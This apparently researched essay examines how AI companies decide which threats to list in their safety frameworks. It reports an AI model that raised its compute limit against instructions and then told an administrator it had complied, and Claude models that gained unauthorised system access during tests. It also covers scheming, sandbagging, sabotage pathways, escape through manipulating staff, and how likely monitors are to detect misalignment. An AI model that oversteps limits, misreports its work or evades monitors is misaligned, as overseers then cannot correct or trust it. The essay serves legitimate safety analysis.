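- **MakeMePay:** GPT-4.5 plays a con artist and asks for money from GPT-4o, an older model with an imaginary $100 to spend. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. It often asked for only two or three dollars, so another OpenAI model raised more in total.
- **MakeMeSay:** GPT-4.5 tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword. It wins if GPT-4o says the word and can't guess afterwards what it was. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time.

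These games are easy to repeat because no people take part, but for the same reason they are weak evidence of how well a model persuades people. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4.5 system card that it was reconsidering its approach. Real influence also depends on how people personalise and spread the content, and the influence operations that OpenAI had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence.

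Less than two months later, OpenAI took persuasion out of its framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It planned to handle the risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its five criteria for a tracked risk (plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy), but it did not say which of them persuasion failed. Measurability is an obvious candidate, since a tracked risk needs tests that "closely track" the potential for severe harm, and OpenAI doubted that its tests did so. However, OpenAI created its research categories partly for capabilities that it could not yet measure rigorously, and it moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, for example. Persuasion could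 have gone there too if measurement had been the only obstacle.

OpenAI pointed instead to its high bar for severe harm. It also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". So it probably judged persuasion too mild or too gradual for the list. That judgement alone would give it a reason to study persuasion less.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini was the first under the new framework. It includes no persuasion rating and neither of the two games.

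| Activity | Before 15 April 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion rating that could block a release | Medium for o3-mini and GPT-4.5 | Dropped |
| MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | In the GPT-4.5 card | Absent from the o3 and o4-mini card |
| Investigating influence operations | One of the precautions for persuasion | Continues outside the framework |
| Social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack) | MakeMeSay served as the test | Part of a research category on long-range autonomy |

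OpenAI therefore kept the monitoring it was already doing and dropped the measurements from its published case for release. One card isn't enough to conclude that OpenAI stopped studying persuasion, and the company wrote that it would continue to study how persuasive its models are and how they affect people's emotional well-being. But the change fits the prediction that when a threat is left out, the research it loses is mainly evaluations a company could cite.

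The same card shows another way that testing for a threat can continue. Scheming was not a tracked category either, but it had a template and an outside organisation, Apollo Research, that specialised in testing for it. Apollo checked whether the models would deceive their developers and users. In one case, a model was limited to 100 computing credits and told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. Apollo distinguished the ability to scheme from the ability to do harm by scheming, which the card credits to the 2024 scheming template.

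### Google DeepMind's category and the study behind it

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025), Flynn, King and Dragan announced a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, and if severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. They wrote that the category built on the company's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people.

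That research was at least 17 months old, since Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues had published a classification of manipulative techniques in April 2024. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) based its tests on that classification. The 2026 paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts, whereas rational persuasion relies on evidence the person can examine.

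Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then gave an opinion again. They learned in one of three ways:

1. They talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
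2. They talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. It also had orders not to deceive them or make up facts.
3. They read a set of cards that favoured one side, with no AI involved.

Participants could then act on their opinion, sometimes at a cost. They could give up part of their bonus to support a campaign, put it into the investment plan they had chosen, or spend it on a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

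On public policy, both versions of the AI beat the cards at strengthening people's opinions, changing their minds and getting them to sign a petition, but not at getting donations. In finance, both versions beat the cards at shifting opinions and at getting people to invest their bonus. The AI did worst on health. It changed more minds than the cards only when it was told to manipulate, and without that instruction it was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a company that tests only British and American users could miss part of the risk.

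In the policy experiments, Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and 8.8% when not. Yet its effects on people were often similar with and without the instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, and attacks on an outside group with more. Akbulut and colleagues also counted every change of mind in the intended direction, even if an honest argument had caused it. Their results are therefore good evidence that Gemini can persuade people in an experiment, but much weaker evidence that it does so by manipulating them.

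Google had reported its first results from this work in November 2025, in the safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro, two months after it added the category. In King (2026), *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company describes these evaluations as the foundation for how it tests its models for manipulation. It has also released the materials so others can repeat the experiments. The category did not start this research, but probably helped turn it into a regular test of new models.

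In the April 2026 version, Google still labels its manipulation level "exploratory", describes research on severe harm from manipulation as "nascent", and warns that it may change the level substantially. Google also introduced lower "tracked" levels in that version but set none for manipulation, so a model that is moderately good at manipulating people triggers no special assessment.

Google's reasoning is close to OpenAI's. Google thinks that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, so it recommends against security measures that would greatly slow innovation. OpenAI also stressed society-wide solutions, and its criteria favour risks that cause immediate harm. The companies seem to disagree more about whether a slow threat belongs on the list than about the threat itself.

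Regulation could also explain Google's decision. The EU code's duty to assess harmful manipulation took effect only a month before Google's announcement. Flynn and colleagues do not mention the code as a reason, but if it was one, Google added the category in response to regulation as well as its own research.

### When the AI itself is the manipulator

OpenAI's old category and Google's new one mostly cover misuse, meaning people using a persuasive model to influence others. A misaligned AI could also manipulate people for its own ends, and its most likely targets are the staff who oversee it. Dassanayake and colleagues argued in July 2025 that researchers had paid much attention to this kind of misuse but little to manipulation by misaligned AI. Work on controlling misaligned AI had mostly dealt with sabotage through computer code, and nobody had a systematic method for assessing manipulation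 of staff.

The six authors wrote the paper through Mentorship for Alignment Research Students, a programme run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. None of them worked on it for an AI company or AISI. Jason Brown and Edward Young of Cambridge University conceived the project and supervised the four lead authors.

Dassanayake and colleagues start from a claim that a company might want to defend, such as that the chance of a model copying its own weights to an outside server is below one in a million per year. A company would normally support this claim by showing that the model can't hack its way out. They add a second branch to the argument, which states that the model won't get out by manipulating an employee. The model might blackmail or bribe someone, or convince a well-meaning researcher that it deserves freedom. Over many conversations, it might also persuade a whole team that safety checks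 are slowing down important work.

The company can defend the new branch in three ways:

- **Inability.** The model fails at manipulation in realistic tests, or lacks a skill it would need, such as long-term planning or a grasp of what other people believe.
- **Control.** The company watches conversations for signs of manipulation, has a second AI rephrase messages to remove persuasive language, deletes personal details from the model's memory and trains staff to resist.
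- **Trustworthiness.** The model doesn't attempt manipulation even when a staged situation gives it a reason to. Dassanayake and colleagues think that current evidence of this kind is too weak to rely on, partly because a model may recognise that the situation is a test.

Good evidence for even the first argument would be expensive. As an example of a threshold, they suggest 99% confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of its attempts at each task. If a tester never sees a success, the number of attempts n has to satisfy

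0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

which gives about 4,600 attempts per task. Realistic tests of manipulation need human participants, so just two tasks would take about 9,200 conversations, nearly as many as there were people in all nine of Google DeepMind's experiments. Some attacks are also unethical to try on people. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest using another AI as the target for blackmail and bribery, which brings back the weakness of OpenAI's games.

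The paper is good evidence that safety-case templates can draw research to threats they barely cover. It applies the types of argument from Clymer and colleagues, and the testing procedure from the control sketch by Korbak and colleagues, to a threat that earlier templates had barely addressed. A small group without a company's resources could do this because much of the structure already existed.

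Companies show much less sign of having used the result. Akbulut and colleagues cite the paper, but only as one example of growing public interest in manipulation by AI. When Google revised its framework nine months after the paper came out, it still classed manipulation as misuse. Its separate level for misalignment might cover some manipulation of staff without naming it. OpenAI's research category on long-range autonomy mentions social engineering, but OpenAI wrote that before the paper appeared. Including a threat in a template can evidently get it into the research literature without getting it into company policy.

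### Persuasion research outside the companies

Two large experiments from 2026 suggest that work on persuasion did not shrink after OpenAI dropped it from its list, at least outside the companies. It might have shrunk if research depended mostly on such lists.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly from AISI and the University of Oxford, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions, and the group had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

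Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, at about 50 words every minute and a half. The AI's main advantage therefore seems to be how much information it can deliver, which fits Google DeepMind's finding that manipulative techniques added little. In a final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

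The AI systems in these experiments included GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released long after it dropped the category. So an outside team was measuring how persuasive OpenAI's models were, with better methods than the two games in the GPT-4.5 system card.

However, people had agreed to take part in those conversations, and few people use chatbots to debate policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters in three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had a normal chatbot, and one of these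 groups had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to influence opinions on a basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had been in a conversation that mentioned the subject. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, which raised the share to 60%. Even if the whole effect of 0.034 standard deviations came from that 60%, the average effect among them would be only about 0.057. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. This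 moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, so a hidden agenda can influence people once the relevant subject comes up.

These results partly support OpenAI's decision. If a chatbot can rarely steer a conversation to its chosen subject without arousing suspicion, persuasion in everyday use may be less dangerous than short experiments suggest. The results are less reassuring about a misaligned AI inside a company, where staff would discuss its permissions, test results and safeguards with it as part of their jobs, giving it many more chances to influence them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI could influence its auditors, but neither team tested this.

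The experiments also weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to measure. In February 2025 OpenAI wanted a way to measure the effects of repeated exposure over time, and by November 2026 Velez and colleagues had built one. They didn't need a company's safety case to justify the work, and their funder, Coefficient Giving, doesn't release AI models. AISI had also made influence over people one of its research areas. For misuse, then, other institutions studied a threat that one company had dropped, though two experiments aren't enough to tell whether total research rose or fell.

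### Which came first

At both companies, the research came before the change to the list, which supports the view that companies change their lists in response to research. OpenAI had doubts about its persuasion tests in February 2025 and dropped the category in April. Google DeepMind had studied manipulation since at least 2024 and added it to its list in 2025.

The companies' publications then changed in the same direction as their lists. OpenAI's next system card no longer included persuasion tests, while Google reported manipulation results for its next major model and followed them with a much larger study. We would expect this if credit affects research, but also if each company had simply made up its mind about the threat. A company that has lost confidence in a test will probably stop running it, with or without a list.

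The comparison has only one company on each side, so any other difference between them could explain the contrast. For instance, Google DeepMind already had a team working on manipulation and might have published its study without a new category. System cards list the tests a company chose to report, but not how many people work on a threat or what those people cost, so OpenAI could have kept its persuasion researchers and published less.

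The contrast between the two companies is also fading, because the EU code led OpenAI to cover harmful manipulation again in its governance framework of May 2026. If persuasion tests return to OpenAI's system cards, that would be better evidence than either of the 2025 changes. Neither company has added or removed a category for manipulation by a misaligned AI, so they provide no natural experiment for that threat.

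## Two threats that critics said were missing: scheming inside companies, and misalignment that spreads during use

Outside critics also try to get threats onto companies' lists. In 2024, one critic complained that companies' safety plans missed scheming by AI systems that the companies use internally. In 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research complained that most risk reports overlook misalignment that spreads from one copy of a system to another. We know roughly when each complaint was made, so we can compare the work on each threat before and after.

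### Scheming inside AI companies

*Companies' safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI* (2024) compares four documents: the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the commitments that 16 AI companies made at the Seoul AI summit. All four implied roughly the same safety case. Before releasing a model, a company would test it for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, and if it found any, it would prevent users from accessing them.

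Those precautions protect against dangerous users, but they do much less about a scheming model that the company already uses for AI research. That work may give the model access to computing power and model weights. The post argues that such a model could probably escape the company's control, and that no company had published a plan to prevent this. It recommends control measures.

The omission was partial. In its policy, Anthropic covered internal use and promised new measures before building a model that could pose this danger. OpenAI wanted "dependable evidence" that a model at its highest risk level was aligned, although according to the post, this level is too high to help. Google DeepMind listed AI research as a risk domain but said little about internal use.

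Research on the threat had also begun. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and others had been publishing on control since 2023, and a commenter on the post wrote that its important parts "aren't novel". Anthropic had also studied scheming in models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, though not necessarily the danger of escape during internal use. Researchers did this work even though it could count for little under the companies' frameworks at the time.

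Companies still had no good way to apply it. According to the post, nobody yet knew how to run a good control evaluation, which tests whether safety measures would stop a model that tried to get round them. Over the next two years, researchers and companies did much of this practical work. The scheming template, Anthropic's three sketches and the control sketch were early steps.

By the summer of 2025 Anthropic was assessing the threat in its own models. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) attributes a substantial part of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to the use of its models inside the company, much as the post had argued. The report also describes three tests of hidden sabotage. In one, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Claude Opus 4 did badly because it could not avoid mentioning the side task in its written reasoning. Anthropic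 was not highly confident that it had brought out the model's full ability on these tests.

In 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, one of whom works at AISI, simulated four more kinds of misbehaviour by AI agents, such as secretly changing code.

The omission may have delayed the companies' own assessments. These came well over a year after the first papers on control, and the frameworks had given companies little reason to start sooner. But waiting was fairly safe. According to the post itself, a developer could make "a great safety case" for any 2024 model by showing that it lacked dangerous capabilities. A company that had assessed sabotage by those models would probably have reached the same conclusion with much more work.

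There is less evidence that the criticism sped things up. Anthropic had promised to extend its policy before the post appeared, and Bowman and colleagues describe the pilot as practice for duties the policy might later impose. The researchers who developed control probably had more influence than the post, because they gave companies ways to address the threat.

Anthropic's work on monitoring grew once it was reporting on sabotage regularly. In October 2025 METR recommended testing the company's monitors against deliberately misaligned models or against incidents that people had found. By February 2026 Anthropic had switched to a stronger monitoring model and expanded its monitor tests. By April it had also tried to fool a key component of the system that monitors training. We would expect this growth if research follows credit, since every report relies on the monitors. But Anthropic's staff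 were also using the models much more, which called for better monitoring anyway.

### Anthropic's list of pathways

Anthropic divides the risk of sabotage into "pathways", its word for threat routes. The list has changed three times since the pilot:

| Pathway | Oct 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread sandbagging on safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
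| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code backdoors for future models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning future models' training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaks that harm the developer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Escape and independent operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting unauthorised operation inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
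| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, both published in February, dropped leaks as a pathway. In the pilot, Anthropic had called leaks the least well mitigated of the nine pathways and the most likely to lead to a significant incident. It had also called them the furthest removed from direct catastrophe, which may be why the later reports dropped them.

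Anthropic had run a small test for this pathway. Opus 4 found documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, and it leaked nothing in 11 scenarios with 10 runs each. If the 110 runs count as independent, this result is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 2.7%. The test lost its most obvious use when the pathway was removed from the list. If omission reduces research, tests like this should have become rarer after February.

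The April list is shorter for a different reason. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use, so Anthropic left out the two pathways that depend on use elsewhere, then restored both in August.

Counting pathways also misses changes in what they cover, because their names stay almost the same. In February, Anthropic's definition of the threat included innocent mistakes by a model in a high-stakes situation. By April it excluded "honest mistakes", and the August report does too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this exclusion, arguing that most of the harm in the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face breach was incidental, so a threat model built around deliberate harm would miss much of it.

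Anthropic never argued that its list of pathways was complete. In the pilot, it wrote that many others exist and that nobody understands them deeply, but it claimed that its evidence would also largely address any other severe form of sabotage. It makes a similar claim in two sentences of the February report, after about ten pages on the eight pathways.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that low risk on all nine pathways indicates low sabotage risk overall, and rated both the reasoning and the information behind this claim as sufficient. Elsewhere METR raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, but none was about a missing pathway. The closest was a minor point, about two pathways already on the list, that a model could harm safety research by steering it in the wrong direction as well as by doing it badly.

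METR's agreement is some evidence for the list, because its reviewers saw unpublished evidence and were willing to disagree with Anthropic on other points. But they gave no separate argument for accepting the list. Much of their review also relied on the limited abilities of Opus 4 and similar models, so even if the list was good enough for Opus 4, it may not be for its successors.

### Misalignment that spreads during use

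Mallen describes the other missing threat in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. It resembles the one Clymer noticed, in which one copy of a model turns against people and wins over the others. A company may correctly conclude from its tests that a model's aims are harmless, but the model can still develop a dangerous aim later, in some rare situation in real use.

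Mallen thinks misalignment that spreads during use is the most plausible way for an AI system to become consistently hostile in the near future, although he considers it quite unlikely with current models. Less capable models could pose this danger because a model that changes after testing doesn't have to hide its aims during tests, as one that schemes from the start does. As a real-world example, he cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, which he attributes to a character trait that spread during use.

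Mallen had written about the risk before. This time he also checked whether companies addressed it when they assessed particular models.

Mallen looked at documents from five companies. Only Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview discussed the spread of misalignment. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model gave an overall assessment of the risk of losing control but did not mention spread. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 included useful evidence, for instance about monitoring, but did not discuss spread either. Mallen found no substantive analysis of loss of control in Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 or xAI's for Grok 4.1, although Google DeepMind had acknowledged related concerns in a separate paper. Two years after the 2024 post, some companies' documents on their newest models still lacked a substantive analysis of the wider threat of losing control to a model.

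Mallen mostly agreed with what Anthropic wrote in the Mythos report about misalignment spreading during use, but he complained that the discussion seemed ad hoc. None of the later sections, including the overall risk assessment, referred to it, and he worried that Anthropic was neglecting the threat in its wider thinking.

Anthropic had discussed the subject before the Mythos report, with about a page on it in the February report. The April section is about three pages long, so Anthropic had expanded its coverage before Mallen criticised the Mythos report, and without making the threat a pathway. This counts against a simple version of the view that leaving a threat off the main list reduces research on it, since the threat can still get some analysis.

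The February report also applied the idea to one pathway, sabotage of government decisions. Anthropic wrote that some risk remained there from misalignment that spreads by itself, but that it seemed very limited. The April report left out that pathway because of the model's limited release, so Anthropic's only link between spread and a pathway was gone by the time Mallen looked.

### Why Anthropic expected to notice

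In February Anthropic argued mainly that people or automated monitors would see misalignment spreading. Copies of the model can communicate only in plain text, through channels that staff or monitors watch. If something unusual reached hundreds of copies over a few days, someone would probably come across it. Most of the pathways would take at least that long to become irreversible, and early attempts might fail in obvious ways.

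Some arithmetic shows where this argument is strong and where it is weak. Anthropic's automated monitor checked at least 10% of prompts from most users of its internal coding tool. Suppose that it recognises half of the suspicious exchanges it checks. Each exchange then has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, and the chance of at least one alarm in 100 independent exchanges is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

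If the monitor recognises only 1 in 100 of the exchanges it checks, the chance of detection falls to about 10%. Misalignment that spreads widely is therefore very likely to be detected if its signs are easy to recognise, but much less likely if they are subtle. Anthropic had tested its monitors in some ways but had not tested the whole system end to end. The monitors also did not cover some internal uses or any use by customers.

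In April Anthropic relied partly on the limits of Mythos Preview, which it thought usually showed less care and strategic skill than getting past the company's monitoring and security would take. Mallen largely agrees but expects these limits to disappear soon. He also doubts that Anthropic could then rely on the good record of earlier models, because he expects greater ability to be what makes the threat possible.

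Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was less confident in one of its assessments of Model 2, a newer internal model, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. This makes it harder to argue that a model is safe because its abilities are limited, though it doesn't show that Model 2 could spread misalignment.

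### What Mallen proposed and what Anthropic did

Mallen asked Anthropic to add a pathway for misalignment that spreads between copies. The closest existing pathway is lasting unauthorised operation inside the company, but misalignment could spread without such operation. He also asked Anthropic to consider, in its overall assessment, whether a model's motives stay stable while people are using it.

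The request about stability may matter more, because misalignment that spreads would weaken the case against several pathways at once. In February Anthropic counted the model's lack of dangerous motives as a strong safeguard on three pathways: widespread sandbagging, poisoned training data and sabotage of government decisions. A model would have to misbehave fairly often to do serious harm through any of these, so misbehaviour limited to rare situations would not be enough. If misalignment can spread, rare misbehaviour may become more frequent. Anthropic rated its monitoring as only a weak safeguard on sandbagging and government decisions, so much less protection would remain there.

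Anthropic did not add the pathway, and its August report lists the same eight as in February. It partly addressed stability. In its main argument in August, Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that shows up in many situations from misalignment limited to certain contexts. It also argues that a model is highly unlikely to misbehave during use in ways that never appeared in training. This concerns how misalignment might first arise, but a company could be right about that and still underestimate how far a rare case would spread. Anthropic had also distinguished context-dependent misalignment since February, so Mallen may not have influenced the change.

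### How an omitted route becomes a residual claim

The August report runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, chiefly Mythos 5 and Model 2. It defines the total risk as the catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned models after safeguards have done their work, and divides it into three parts:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through any other pathway + risk from engineered misalignment

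Engineered misalignment means that a person or an AI system made the model misaligned on purpose. The other two parts cover misalignment that arises by accident. The formula is true by definition, since every case falls into exactly one part. What matters is how well Anthropic can show that each part is small:

| Part of the risk | Claims in support | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| The eight pathways | Six, three of which have 13 sub-claims between them | Tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models |
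| Any other pathway | One | Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could cause harm, and these are the pathways it found |
| Engineered misalignment | One | It is hard to do without detection, and few people would have a motive |

For the eight pathways, Anthropic divides the risk again, into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment across many situations, and unknown misalignment in certain contexts. It calculates each as

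risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards miss

Anthropic has seen examples of known misalignment, but argues that the harm is low and that safeguards would catch most of it. It considers unknown misalignment across many situations very unlikely, but is only somewhat confident that safeguards would limit the harm. For misalignment in certain contexts, it argues that the chance and the harm, taken together, are low.

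Much of this depends on the claim that the models are bad at hiding what they do. Anthropic treats the absence of alarming behaviour as evidence of safety, which works only if it would have noticed such behaviour. Some of the arguments also depend on several steps all being true. To show that safeguards would catch reversible harm, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would try repeatedly, that monitoring would cover many of the attempts, that the monitors would detect at least one, and that staff would then respond in time. If each step is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is only about 66%.

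Even so, a critic can dispute any of these steps, and Anthropic can run a test to support it. The claim about other pathways offers far less to test. If Anthropic does not count the spread of misalignment under one of the eight pathways, only the general claim that the list is good enough covers it, and that same claim also covers every pathway nobody has thought of.

How much this matters depends on whether the safeguards for the listed pathways also work on the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the eight pathways make up 90% of the risk before safeguards, and that safeguards cut that part a hundredfold. The remaining risk, as a share of the original total, would be:

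| Reduction on other pathways | Left from the eight pathways | Left from other pathways | Other pathways' share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredfold | 0.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Tenfold | 0.9% | 1% | 53% |
| None | 0.9% | 10% | 92% |

In the bottom row, even perfect research on the eight pathways would remove only about a twelfth of the remaining risk. Anthropic argued in February that similar safeguards would deal with most other pathways, which is close to the assumption in the top row. That is reasonable for a new kind of sabotage by a model whose motives Anthropic has measured correctly, but less so for a pathway that changes those motives after they are measured.

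Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's claim about other pathways for a related reason. He finds the eight useful and necessary but does not think that ruling them out rules out everything else. Anthropic chose its safeguards with these pathways in mind, so he thinks success against them is weak evidence that the safeguards would work against an unexpected one. The evidence would be better if the eight were like a "held out test set", examples that nobody had looked at while designing the safeguards. Anthropic could create such a set by asking outsiders to write new pathways, then check how well its existing safeguards handle them without any changes.

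The August structure also gives a company little reason to study a route outside the list. Good results on a listed pathway support one of the six claims about the eight pathways. Evidence that an unlisted route is dangerous weakens the claim that the list is sufficient, while evidence that it is harmless rules out only one of many possible routes. Outside critics have the opposite incentive because finding a missing route makes their work useful.

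Critics have so far analyzed the missing threats more than they have experimented on them. Mallen suggests control measures aimed at the spread of misalignment, continual checks on models in use, and training that gives a model a more stable character. These could become research projects, but he was already interested in the threat when he noticed that the reports left it out. The best example of a review leading to new work began with a specific question about a claim already in a report, rather than a missing threat. METR asked how much Anthropic's training had discouraged Opus 4 from revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic had first called this pressure negligible, but it investigated further, found that this might be wrong, and revised its report.

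Real incidents have also changed Anthropic's assessment. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A contractor's test environment had given the models internet access by mistake. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a separate test. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found the first three cases only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI, and asks whether it would notice worse behaviour.

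Anthropic then raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" but left the number of pathways on its list at eight. It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating but cited the incidents as a reason for more uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

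## Threats studied without a place in safety cases: gradual loss of human influence and groups of AI agents

Unlike misalignment that spreads during use, two other threats don't begin with a model that turns against people. People might slowly lose their influence over society to AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask, and AI agents that are harmless individually might do damage together. None of the main safety-case templates focuses on either threat. If research on them grew anyway, then leaving a threat out of the templates doesn't stop research on it, though it may still affect who does the work.

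### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, but more because these systems have always needed people to run. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and has the money to pay for it mainly because they can do useful work too.

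If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, people could lose their influence in several steps:

1. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that let AI decide, so more of them hand decisions over.
2. Less money goes to workers. They have less to spend, and a strike no longer threatens anyone.
3. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, which gives them less reason to represent their citizens.
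4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop.

In the milder outcome, people stay well off but have little say in the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Neither outcome requires an AI system to lie or rebel. Kulveit and colleagues think the worse one could plausibly end in human extinction. They write that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this loss of influence, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

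*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because mass unemployment might lead voters to demand limits on AI long before they lose the power to impose them. In reply to a similar objection, Kulveit and colleagues say that people might try to protect their economic position through the state, but that companies would be using their economic power to influence the state at the same time. Their reply shows how resistance could fail, but gives much less reason to expect that it would.

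Gradual loss of human influence fits badly into a safety case because it could continue even if a developer could defend every claim about its own model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. According to the paper, much of the risk management would have to happen "downstream", in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. A safety case would therefore need evidence about wages, taxes and elections, which a developer can neither test before release nor control afterwards.

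### Harm from agents that are safe alone

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a long report on groups of AI agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the ways such groups can fail by what the agents want:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate, which can happen even if each one faithfully serves its own user.
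- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they ought to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

Critics complain that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how such tests can mislead. Groups of four Claude agents had to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that should have led the group to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so testing the agents one at a time would have made all the models look nearly perfect. But groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of the other models in only 17 to 36%.

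Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making some mistake, and a company runs 100 copies of it. On average one copy will make the mistake, however similar the copies are. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that half of them make it is practically zero. If they all behave identically, there is a 1% chance that all 100 do. Testing one agent gives the same result, 1%, in both cases.

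In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their version of a program the same name. In another, agents competing for a computer's limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents to conform less in real use, where they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude, but still much more than people do.

Groups of agents also complicate a developer's argument that a model isn't capable of some harm, because a group may find things that its members would miss working alone. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21, with only 12 flaws in common. But the group used about four times as much text and could search anywhere in the code, while the separate agents were assigned to fixed places. The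 two methods were about equally efficient in the parts of the code that both searched. The result is therefore weak evidence that groups are more capable, and better evidence that a test can miss a lot by restricting where agents search.

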